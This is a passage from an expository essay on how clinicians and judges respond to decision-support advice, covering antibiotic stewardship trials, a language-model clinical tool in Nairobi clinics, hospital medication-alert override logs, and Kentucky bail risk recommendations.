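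In the threshold model, a phone call is a much larger burden than writing a sentence, so even a resident who was sure her patient needed the antibiotic might delay it. The alert also changed the default, because an order didn't go through unless someone defended it.

### A system that gives its own reason

In the four INSPIRE trials, the burden of justifying a disagreement fell mainly on the system. When a patient arrives in hospital with a serious infection, the physician must choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacteria. Many physicians choose an extended-spectrum drug, which also works against resistant bacteria, in case the patient has them. Most patients don't, and the drug exposes them to side effects and encourages resistance.

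In the INSPIRE trials, physicians saw a prompt when they ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic during the first three days, outside intensive care, for a patient whose estimated risk of a resistant infection was below about 10%. The prompt showed the estimate for that patient and the specific bacteria the drug was meant to cover, and recommended a standard antibiotic. In the abdominal trial, physicians could switch with one click. They could also ignore the recommendation.

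The comparison is useful because physicians in both groups of hospitals were supposed to document why they were prescribing an antibiotic. The physicians' burden of justification was therefore roughly the same in both groups, and the prompt added a reason from the advisor.

All four trials took place in HCA Healthcare, the largest private chain of community hospitals in the United States, and randomised whole hospitals. CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship prompt linked to improved antibiotic prescribing in 2 trials* reports results from 59 hospitals, with 96,451 pneumonia patients and 127,403 patients with urinary tract infections. Use of extended-spectrum antibiotics in the first three days fell by 28.4% for pneumonia and 17.4% for urinary tract infections, relative to routine care. For the later trials, in 92 hospitals, Shryock's *Targeted alerts may help doctors choose the right antibiotics*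 (2025) reports reductions of 28% for skin and soft tissue infections and 35% for abdominal infections.

The safety results were mostly reassuring. Pneumonia patients stayed in hospital for an average of 6.8 days in the hospitals with prompts and 7.1 days in the others, a difference that wasn't significant, and the urinary trial had similar results. Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection*, found that length of stay was no worse with prompts, by the standard they had set in advance. Their result for the time until a patient moved to intensive care was too imprecise to show whether prompts made it worse, though slightly fewer patients moved to intensive care in the hospitals with prompts (3.4% against 3.6%).

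In the abdominal trial, physicians who saw the prompt switched to a standard antibiotic only 12.2% of the time (1,255 of 10,256). The share of patients who got any extended-spectrum drug still fell by 12.5 percentage points relative to routine care. Most of that reduction came from physicians who chose a standard antibiotic in the first place and never saw a prompt. If each switch was one patient, the switches account for about 2.5 of the 12.5 points, or a fifth.

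Physicians rejected the advice seven times in eight, and someone who looked only at that rate might well turn the system off. The prompts could have taught physicians over several months that resistant infections were rare, and those who still ordered the stronger drug may have been the hardest to persuade or may have known something about the patient. Gohil and colleagues also checked another possible explanation, that physicians were avoiding the prompt by recording some other kind of infection. They found no sign of this, as physicians in both groups recorded an abdominal infection as the reason for the antibiotic about equally often.

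It is less clear whether the estimate for the individual patient mattered. The algorithm classified more than 98% of patients with abdominal infections as low risk, and fewer than 2% of those turned out to have resistant bacteria. Telling physicians that almost none of these patients have a resistant infection would have given them most of the same information. Perhaps physicians find an estimate for a specific patient more convincing. Gohil and colleagues also suggest that having the estimate in the record may have eased worries about being sued. If so, the recommendation made physicians less afraid to choose an option they may already have suspected was right.

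Clinicians at the hospitals with prompts also received extra education and reports on their own prescribing. In the *INSPIRE-ASP Pneumonia Trial*, they got feedback on how they had responded to the prompts as well. So the INSPIRE trials show that a hospital can change prescribing a great deal without making physicians defend each override, but they don't show that the reasons the system gave caused the change by themselves.

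### A language model in Nairobi

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the system closest to the AI advisors that philosophers now argue about. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the visit record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the record to a language model (GPT-4o at the time). The model returns a colour, a rationale and a suggested action.

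Green means no concerns. Yellow produces a bell icon, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red produces a pop-up that she has to view and acknowledge before she continues. Although the system has to give reasons, she can then change or keep her decision without explaining why, and her choice is final.

The timing of the advice affected how easily clinicians could accept it. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. This difficulty did not come from any rule about justification.

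Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, the tool ran silently and recorded the warnings they would have seen, so Penda could compare how often each group left a serious problem unresolved. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda measured unresolved problems by the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any part of the record was still red.

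In the first month, clinicians who saw the warnings and had to acknowledge each one had only a slightly lower left-in-red rate than clinicians who didn't see them. Penda reviewed the warnings and thought they were generally good, so it started a campaign. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Penda also sent each clinician her own rate and told her which tenth of her peers she fell into. Many were surprised by where they stood, and the rate then fell substantially.

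The share of visits with an initial red warning also fell, from 45% to 35%, among clinicians who could see the warnings. As in the INSPIRE trials, part of the effect came before there was any disagreement to record.

108 physicians who didn't know about the tool rated the quality of care in the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about 5.5 and 7 fewer per 100 visits. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

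These are impressive results for a tool that clinicians can ignore. But the raters saw only the records, and the tool encourages clinicians to write better ones, so some of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care, as with BEAGLE's urine tests. That seems most likely for history-taking, which had the largest reduction, and less likely for the choice of drugs.

When used as a target, the left-in-red rate also penalizes clinicians for leaving red warnings unresolved that they were right to dismiss. This hardly matters if Penda's warnings are nearly always good. With a less reliable model or more expert clinicians, ranking clinicians by this rate would push them to follow the software when they should override it.

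### Effort, exposure and information

A prompt for a written reason does several things at once. It takes effort to answer, it exposes the decision to other people, and it usually contains some information about why the decision might be wrong. The trials combined these in different ways:

| | What it took to go ahead | Who might notice | What the clinician learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable justification | A tick and a sentence, or a blank | Anyone reading the chart | The guideline |
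| Suggested alternatives | Nothing | Nobody in particular | Other treatments |
| Peer comparison | Nothing | The sender of the emails | Her own rate and that of the best performers |
| BEAGLE, PSA and urine tests | A sentence or a blank | Anyone reading the chart | Harms and professional norms |
| Near hard stop | Usually a phone call | The pharmacist | The danger of the combination |
| INSPIRE | Declining the advice | The team that reviewed prescribing | The patient's estimated risk |
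| AI Consult | Acknowledging the warning | Penda's managers and coaches | The model's objection to her decision |

No two rows differ in only one column, so comparing them can only give hints. The effort of writing a reason probably wasn't the main cause of the effect in the antibiotic trial. Clinicians could leave the box empty, but the record would then show that they had. Peer comparison and Penda's rankings also worked without any writing. This suggests that the main cause was the fear of being seen, or at least the wish to look good. The laboratory experiments on accountability also support this explanation, although professional pilots were an exception.

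But the effects of exposure and information are also hard to separate. A clinician who learns that the best performers almost never prescribe antibiotics for a cold may feel ashamed or may conclude that she has been wrong about colds, and either would reduce her prescribing.

Evidence on the effect of information alone is mixed. Persell and colleagues mention a trial by Ho and colleagues in which interruptive alerts much like BEAGLE's didn't significantly reduce overuse. Those alerts stated the recommendations but didn't stress harms, compare clinicians with their peers or ask for reasons. Persell and colleagues also mention a non-randomised study at veterans' clinics in Los Angeles, where PSA testing fell after a simple recommendation against it. The BEAGLE trial had no group with plain alerts, so its designers can't tell whether their careful wording or the request for a reason added anything.

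A trial could separate these effects fairly easily. Every clinician would see the same alert with the same information. One group could dismiss it with a click, a second would have to type a reason that the software then deleted, and a third would have to type a reason that went into the chart. The clinicians would need to know which rule applied to them. Comparing the first two groups would show the combined effect of effort and reflection, and comparing the second and third would show the added effect of exposure.

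If exposure accounts for most of the effect, a hospital could drop the text box and send each clinician a summary of her overrides instead. If the typing itself helps, the hospital could keep the box and promise not to use its contents against anyone. Clinicians might then give more honest reasons, and there would be less pressure on a clinician who is right to override but finds it hard to explain why.

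## What hospital override logs record

When a hospital asks for override reasons, it logs them, and the log can run to millions of entries. Most published logs come from medication alerts, which apply fixed rules about doses, allergies and drug interactions. These logs show what people write when they have to justify themselves many times a day in routine work, outside a trial.

### From alert to log entry

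*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical system, used by 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software checks it against the patient's medication list, using about 5,000 interaction rules. If the combination could kill the patient, the doctor must stop one of the drugs before continuing. If it could cause serious injury, the doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. Milder warnings don't interrupt the doctor.

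To override a drug interaction alert, a prescriber has to pick a reason: she will monitor the patient, she will adjust the dose, the patient has already tolerated the combination, there is no reasonable alternative, or "other", with a text field. The log records the two drugs, the date, the practice, her name and her reason.

Later, two reviewers usually judge a sample of the overrides independently and settle disagreements by discussion or by asking a third reviewer. A group of physicians and pharmacists writes the criteria in advance. For example, *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) called an override of an allergy alert inappropriate if the patient had a documented immune reaction to the drug, hadn't tolerated it since, and wasn't undergoing desensitisation.

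### Override rates and appropriate overrides

The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies, including two large ones by Nanji and colleagues. In their outpatient study, prescribers overrode 82,889 (52.6%) of the 157,483 alerts they got on about two million orders. Reviewers examined 600 of these overrides and judged about half appropriate. In the inpatient study, at a 793-bed teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of overrides were appropriate.

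These averages hide enormous differences between types of alert. The table gives the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate in Nanji and colleagues' two studies and in a study of six intensive care units in Boston:

| Type of alert | Outpatients | Inpatients | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 92% | 97% | 83% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | n/a |
| Drug not on the approved list | 57% | 83% | n/a |
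| Interaction between drugs | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| Drug unsuitable at the patient's age | 39% | 26% | 14% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 12% | 2% | 88% |

Outpatient prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate (77% and 78%), yet reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones. In the formula for final accuracy, the two types have almost the same $o$ but, if the reviewers were right, very different $q$.

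In intensive care, by contrast, about half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned potassium and magnesium, and the researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. The hospital's old in-house software hadn't shown them. When the hospital moved to a commercial system in 2015, it lost years of tailoring, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

Reviewers in these studies usually agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.89 in the outpatient study and 0.96 in the inpatient one. High agreement mostly shows that two people applied the same criteria in the same way. Slight and colleagues, whose team included Nanji, studied interaction alerts for outpatients over the same three years and judged 68% of overrides appropriate, not 12%. Their kappa was also high (0.84), and they had deliberately sampled the 62 prescribers with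 the highest override rates. For kidney alerts in those years, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports 29%, again compared with 12%. The result depends heavily on the sample and criteria, so a single figure for "appropriate overrides" deserves little weight.

A log can also reflect the behavior of a few prescribers more than that of the whole hospital. In the kidney study, 40 of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode about 90% of those alerts.

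Five of the 23 studies in the review looked for harm, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. In the intensive care study, the most detailed of the five, two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides and found 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who didn't know these verdicts, then checked whether patients who got the drug had suffered the kind of injury the alert warned about. They found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

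This suggests that the criteria reflect a real difference in risk, though the study can't show that the overrides caused the injuries. Only 4 of the 56 injuries were definite, and many of the others were changes in heart rhythm measurements, which have several causes in intensive care. The rates also imply that roughly three quarters of the injuries followed *appropriate* overrides, because these were much more common. Eliminating every inappropriate override would therefore still have left most of the injuries.

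### What people pick from the menu

For *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected a year of drug interaction alerts from 10 American sites. Prescribers overrode 91% of about 3.1 million alerts. Together, the sites offered 177 distinct reasons for overriding an alert, with from 3 to 100 on a single menu.

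Half of the 177 reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions, typically because a site used one list for every kind of medication alert. A doctor prescribing two interacting drugs could give "Patient is NOT pregnant" or "Barrett's esophagus" as the reason. Prescribers picked these unrelated reasons 84,911 times, about 4% of the total, and some were presumably clicking whatever was closest.

Three categories made up 78% of the reasons: the prescriber will monitor the patient or take precautions (40%), the interaction isn't clinically significant (20%), and the benefit outweighs the risk (18%). These shares depend heavily on which prescribers were asked and which reasons they could choose. One site required a reason for every override and supplied two thirds of the reasons in the study. Only half of the sites offered any version of "will monitor", so prescribers elsewhere who planned to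 monitor the patient had to pick another reason or give none.

At the eight sites that made reasons optional, prescribers gave one for 37% of overrides. A short list of reasons doesn't guarantee that prescribers will choose one. Two sites listed only three reasons each, and prescribers chose one for 8% of overrides at the first site and 82% at the second.

Some entries, such as "Order this agent, will stop other drug", record a prescriber following the alert rather than disagreeing with it. Some systems don't let prescribers stop the older drug from the alert screen, so they have to override the alert and then remember to stop the drug. Other entries, such as "Defer to pharmacist", pass the question to someone else. The software may not tell the pharmacist, in which case nobody takes responsibility for the answer.

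Wright and colleagues found little literature on why hospitals collect reasons for overrides, but they list four common purposes. A reason can show in a malpractice case that the prescriber knew about the risk, save the pharmacist a phone call, make the prescriber reconsider, or help the hospital improve its alerts. These purposes call for different answers. "Will monitor" is a good answer for a court and may satisfy the pharmacist, but it gives someone trying to fix the alert almost no useful information.

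The least informative log comes from two hospitals in Riyadh. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides there. For 38% of them, the physician chose the menu option "No Overridden Reason Selected". For another 43%, the physician chose "Physician Approved Override", which shows only that a physician overrode the alert. Physicians typed something in 13,461 cases, and 68% of these entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

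But when reviewers checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records, they judged 79% appropriate. So a worthless reason is weak evidence of a bad decision, and may only reflect a bad alert. In hospital wards, the system produced 323 alerts for every 100 medication orders. A physician who made up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could get several duplicate-drug warnings, and there seems to be little he could usefully have written to explain overriding them.

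### What people type when colleagues can read it

Prescribers can use free text to give reasons that a menu doesn't list. *Development of an algorithm to assess appropriateness of overriding alerts* (2015) covers 5,000 overrides of alerts about drugs outside a hospital's approved list. Prescribers typed more than 1,150 different reasons, which the researchers sorted into nine categories. Wright and colleagues, however, did not collect free text, partly because they knew from earlier work that it often contains confidential patient information and sometimes passwords.

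People might write their reasons more carefully if they expect colleagues to read them. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examines 560 reasons written by 50 primary care clinicians in Chicago. The clinicians were responding to pilot prompts whose answers colleagues could see, like those in the antibiotic and BEAGLE trials. The prompts covered opioids, risky drug combinations in older patients, and unnecessary tests.

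The average reason was 29 characters long, or about five words. Many clinicians named a diagnosis or symptom ("anxiety", "acute pain"). Others gave context, such as a short course of treatment or failed alternatives, or mentioned a conversation with the patient, sometimes in one word ("discussed"). One entry was "covering for Dr. X". A few were much better, including one for a PSA test that described bone pain, an earlier abnormal result and a suspicion of cancer that had spread.

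Three physicians rated how clinically appropriate each reason was, and put 65% in the "uncertain" category. They had to discuss 70% of the entries to agree on a category. The raters saw only the text in the box and not the rest of the record, so their ratings show that a colleague who read only the box usually couldn't tell whether the decision was sound, not that most of the decisions were doubtful. If visible prompts improve decisions, as some of the trials suggest, they probably don't do so by producing persuasive arguments.

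### Comparing the reason with the chart

Slight and colleagues did something more revealing and checked whether the reasons were true. They first screened 496 overrides and judged 338 acceptable, given the drugs involved and the reason. They then searched those patients' charts for evidence that matched the reason:

| Reason in the log | What the reviewer looked for | How often it was there |
|---|---|---|
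| Will monitor as recommended | The relevant test, ordered in time (within two weeks for digoxin, for example) | 43 of 121 |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | The recommended change, or monitoring and any change it called for | 21 of 35 |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time on the newer drug (five half-lives) | 63 of 78 |
| Other, with no explanation | Any possible reason in the notes | 70 of 80 |

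Prescribers who gave no explanation did best in this comparison, though it slightly favors them because finding some possible reason in a chart is easier than finding one particular test. Still, they often had a good reason, most commonly that the patient had taken both drugs before, while prescribers who promised to monitor failed to do so almost two thirds of the time.

Overall, the chart supported the prescriber's reason in 214 of the 338 cases. If an override counts as appropriate only when the prescriber also does what she said she would do, the appropriate share falls from 68% to 43%. Experience didn't help, since the chart supported the reasons for about 47% of staff physicians' overrides and 75% of everyone else's, as calculated from the published percentages.

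The other reasons can be inaccurate without being lies. A doctor who clicks "will monitor" may mean it and then forget, or the patient may never come back for the test. She may also have a real reason that would take a minute to explain, such as years of experience with this combination, and click "will monitor" because it's at the top of the list and sounds responsible. That entry doesn't describe her thinking, even if she does order the test. Some entries are false. Prescribers claimed that 78 patients had already tolerated both drugs. The charts of 15 contained no evidence of this, though a few of those patients may have taken the drugs elsewhere.

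Override logs record a fact about the patient and a promise to act later in the same way. The fact can be checked when the prescriber gives it, but the promise can be checked only weeks later, when nobody is checking. Such promises are very common. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of its 1,243 firings, and in 89% of these overrides they said they would do something later, such as repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

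Wright and colleagues sensibly suggest letting the prescriber order the test from the alert itself, so that clicking "will monitor" would arrange the monitoring. The prescriber would then justify her override by acting on the warning, and no one would have to judge whether she was sincere. Only one of their ten sites let prescribers order tests this way, and only for a few interactions.

### A common vocabulary for overrides

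Since every hospital writes its own menu, researchers struggle to compare logs. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality has funded two reports on the problem. For *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024), the researchers gathered reasons from 30 articles and six organisations, and sorted them into six groups:

- The advice doesn't apply to this patient.
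- It arrived at the wrong time or went to the wrong person.
- The recipient disputes the evidence behind it.
- The recipient worries about the effects on the patient's health.
- It conflicts with what the patient wants or values.
- Following it is inconvenient or not feasible.

This list is useful for identifying what a disagreement is about, and Pozzi and colleagues' distinction between missing evidence, different weighing of evidence and different values fits it fairly well. The list also includes reasons that philosophers tend to neglect, such as an alert that appears before the doctor has met the patient. An override for that reason isn't a disagreement about medicine, so arguing about the patient wouldn't settle it.

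The taxonomy allows for patients as well as clinicians to decline advice, but for patients the existing menus mostly offered only "patient refused" or something similar. Boxwala and colleagues keep that option separate from the six groups to discourage its use, because it doesn't distinguish a patient who can't afford a test from one who fears a drug's side effects.

The follow-up, *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025), turns the taxonomy's 28 subgroups into short phrases for real menus, some with a blank to fill in ("Contraindication: ____"). It also discusses how to give each reason a standard code, so that a hospital that writes "Inaccurate allergy" and one that writes "Allergy is erroneous" would record the same code.

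Standard codes would make override reasons easier to count but no more accurate. In one of the report's examples, clinicians often pick "Benefits outweigh risks" when they prescribe high-dose opioids after surgery, and the health system responds by adjusting the alert's threshold. That would be a good response if the clinicians had weighed the benefits, but they may have picked the phrase out of habit because it fits any prescription. The health system should read some charts to find out before it weakens the warning.

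### Using the log to repair the advisor

Logs are probably most useful for finding faults in the alerts. Rehr and colleagues studied the override reason "Inaccurate warning" in six intensive care units, where prescribers could override an alert without giving a reason. Only 22 of 493 prescribers ever chose it, for 268 of 26,501 overrides, so those who did seem to have believed the warning was wrong.

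The researchers reviewed 93 of these overrides, which involved allergies, doses and interactions, and judged 61 appropriate. Some allergy alerts were obviously faulty. One patient's reaction to seafood was on file as an allergy to iodine, which triggered a warning about the heart drug amiodarone. But the researchers judged none of the 15 interaction overrides appropriate. Those warnings were accurate, and the patients were at some risk. Perhaps the prescribers meant that the risk was small in a unit with constant monitoring, which is a different claim and might have been reasonable.

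Prescribers called 48 allergy alerts inaccurate, but only one of those alerts led anyone to correct the patient's allergy record during the stay. In the other cases, the next doctor would get the same false warning and have to explain overriding it again. The hospital's old software handled this better because a prescriber who said that the patient didn't have the allergy could immediately delete it from the record.

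Other faults lie in the conditions that trigger an alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists several. One alert, meant to remind physicians to check a new patient's home medications, also fired if they opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another, meant to identify patients at risk of suicide, relied on old diagnoses such as depression instead of the reason for the current admission. The people who maintain the software had to change it, because making clinicians write better reasons would not have improved either alert.

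Hospitals also remove alerts. After less than a year, the two hospitals in Riyadh switched off a reminder to change patients from injections to tablets. Physicians had overridden it 98% of the time, and reviewers judged all 18 overrides they sampled appropriate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) describes a nurse-led search for interruptive alerts to retire or redesign.

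It would be a mistake to decide what to do about an alert from its override rate alone. Hospitals would then treat the outpatient allergy and kidney alerts studied by Nanji and colleagues the same way, though prescribers were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A better procedure is to use the override rate to choose which alerts to investigate, the recorded reasons to guess what is wrong, and the charts to decide what to do.

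### Logs from machine-learning advisors

Systems that learn from data can raise far fewer alerts than systems with fixed rules. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports on MedGuard, a machine-learning system that suggests diagnoses in its medication alerts. MedGuard raised an alert on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, whereas the Riyadh system produced 87 alerts per 100 orders. Physicians accepted 56.55% of MedGuard's alerts. The same paper gives an alert rate of 0.4% and an acceptance rate of 43% for MedAware, another machine-learning system.

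The high acceptance rate is encouraging, but it combines two different responses. Some physicians changed the prescription, while others kept the drug and added a missing diagnosis to the record. The second group in effect justified the original prescription, yet the log counts their response as agreement with the system. Usually the diagnosis was presumably correct and the physician had forgotten to enter it. But a physician could also add a plausible diagnosis just to get past the software's check, and the log would still count that as acceptance.

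Comparable logs from language-model advisors are scarce. Penda's tool in Nairobi, for instance, doesn't collect override reasons.

### The missing record of acceptances

All of these systems prompt for reasons only when someone rejects the advice, if they prompt at all. Researchers who study whether clinicians responded appropriately almost always sample overrides rather than acceptances. Both reports by Boxwala and colleagues also cover only reasons for declining. If a wrong alert leads a doctor to cancel a drug her patient needed, the log records a success.

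Researchers have long known about this possibility. HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* summarises a framework by McCoy and colleagues for evaluating both alerts and the responses to them. One of its four outcomes is an unintended adverse consequence of the alert. A study that samples only overrides misses cases where following the advice caused harm.

This matters much more with an accurate advisor that people trust than when people reject nearly everything, as they did in Riyadh. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right. A physician overrides 30 of them, and 20 of those overrides are correct. Reviewers who check every override will find 10 mistakes, but they will miss the 30 wrong recommendations she accepted, so they will find only 10 of her 40 mistakes. If she stopped overriding altogether, she would make 50 mistakes and the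 log would record none of them.

A low override rate can therefore be a warning sign. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (2026) recommends breaking override rates down by seniority and specialty, since a junior physician who accepts most alerts may be relying on them too much. It also suggests recording the physician's own list of possible diagnoses before she sees the AI's, or having a second reader who doesn't see the AI's answer.

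Medication alerts appear after the prescriber has entered an order, so the log shows what she intended to do before she saw the advice, which it couldn't if an AI gave its answer first. Accepting an alert therefore means she changed her mind.

Hospitals could also ask clinicians to give a reason each time they accept a recommendation, as Jongsma and Sand's symmetry argument implies. Given what clinicians type when they override, this would probably produce millions of entries reading "agree". It seems better to sample accepted recommendations and judge them from the charts, as reviewers already do with overrides. Clinicians wouldn't have to type anything extra, and the data often exist already. For example, the three years of alerts that Slight and colleagues studied included 9,883 that prescribers had accepted.

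## Courts, statutes and jurors

Courts are a good place to study disagreement between humans and algorithms, because statutes often specify who must give reasons, and many judges rule on similar cases. But a judge's override can be harder to check than a physician's, which a reviewer can compare with the patient's chart. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done while free.

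### Two words on the phone

In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer phones a judge within 24 hours of an arrest and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge then takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial.

From March 2011, the officers used a checklist of 12 questions to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the points. A pending case counted for seven, and most other risk factors counted for one or two. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. For example, a defendant with a pending case, an earlier misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug abuse and no verified local address had 13 points. If he also had no verified means of support, he had 14 and moved from moderate to high risk. The officers told judges the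 risk level but not the points.

In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge who wanted to set money bail despite the recommendation had to give a reason, but Albright notes that saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

Other parts of the same law were stricter. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011) gave most defendants a credit of $100 towards their bail for each day in jail, and a judge who refused to release someone on this basis had to give the reasons in a written order. Another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) required a written order to deny release in drug cases where a conviction could lead to presumptive probation. In ordinary bail cases, by comparison, a judge had to do little more than choose a standard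 reason such as "flight risk", which names a legal ground for setting bail but gives no evidence that it applies to the defendant.

### What the recommendation changed

Albright studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. She first compared how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who didn't. This differences-in-differences design uses the high-risk cases to estimate what would have happened to the others without the law. Before the law, judges released about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised this by about 15 percentage points, an increase of roughly half.

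High-risk defendants are quite different from the rest, however, and something else might have affected the two groups differently. So she also compared defendants with similar scores, 13 and 14 points. After the law, having just under 14 points raised a defendant's chance of avoiding money bail by 12.7 percentage points. Some of this gap had other causes, because the judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants with 14 points were more likely to have felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one (a differences-in-discontinuities design) leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

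One more correction is necessary, because the law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which some of them had ignored. Albright estimated how many by looking at the border between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Let $L$ be the effect, in percentage points, of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". The effect of the recommendation is then

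$$6.2 - 0.2L$$

$L$ can be at most 8.1, because 80% of it cannot exceed the old gap of 6.5 points. The recommendation therefore raised the rate of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%, for defendants near the border.

Since most judges already knew the risk level, the recommendation gave them little new information about the defendant. Albright attributes its effect to a shift in blame, because after the law, a judge who released the wrong person could point out that the legislature had recommended it. The decision model penalizes a wrong override, while this effect reduces the consequences of a mistake for a judge who follows the recommendation. Albright also gives an example of the penalty. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, the district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

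A simpler explanation is that some judges may have become more lenient just because they thought the law required it. Albright calls the statute's instruction a recommendation, but the text is an order: if a defendant poses a low risk, "the court shall order the defendant released". The result may therefore not apply to a software company's recommendation, which doesn't have the authority of a legislature. Research on sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which Albright cites, might be better evidence on this point. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and their mistakes affected the sentences that judges imposed.

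Albright's study can't separate the effect of the duty to give a reason from that of the recommendation, because both began on the same day and applied to the same cases. The 30–40% includes any effect the duty had. The pattern across risk scores is weak evidence that the duty mattered. Before the law, judges denied lenient bail to about 40% of defendants with no risk points and 82% of those with 13. The law cut the first rate by 14.8 percentage points, more than a third, and the second by 10.1, about an eighth. Having to give a reason could explain the difference, since it is harder to call someone a flight risk if he has a clean record and a verified address, but so could judges caring less about setting bail in low-score cases. To separate the two explanations, some counties would have to give judges the same recommendation and let them depart from it without giving a reason.

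### Whether judges were right to override

The Kentucky results measure leniency, not accuracy. The legislature chose a threshold that led to a recommendation of release without money bail for 90% of defendants. Judges had been granting such release to about a third, so a judge who resisted the recommendation might have been right.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether judges' overrides were good. They studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Each judge saw a report with two risk scores and a recommendation, and could override the recommendation for any reason. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

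A judge can override an algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant, or because she would rather jail fewer people in general. To set aside the general preference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm *at her own release rate*. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those people with the rate among the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. (Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends.)

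The difficulty is that she will have jailed some of the people with low scores, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The solution relies on the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a given shift. The judges therefore saw similar mixes of defendants. The calculation goes like this:

1. Take all the defendants with scores below some cutoff, such as everyone the algorithm recommended releasing.
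2. For each judge, plot the share of this group she released against the misconduct rate among those she released.
3. Draw a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people whom judges jailed.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

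The algorithm recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants, and for that group the line reaches a misconduct rate of 13.8%. A judge who released the same share of her defendants and had a rate of 16% would therefore have done about 2.2 points worse than the algorithm. The line doesn't have to extend far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

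This is hard to believe, but another figure supports it. The misconduct rate among people the judges released was 15.9%, while the estimated rate for *all* defendants was 14.7%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, those they jailed would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%. That last number is very rough, as an error of one point in the 14.7% changes it by about six. (Releasing everyone would still have led to slightly more misconduct in total, about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13.2, in exchange for freeing another 17 people.)

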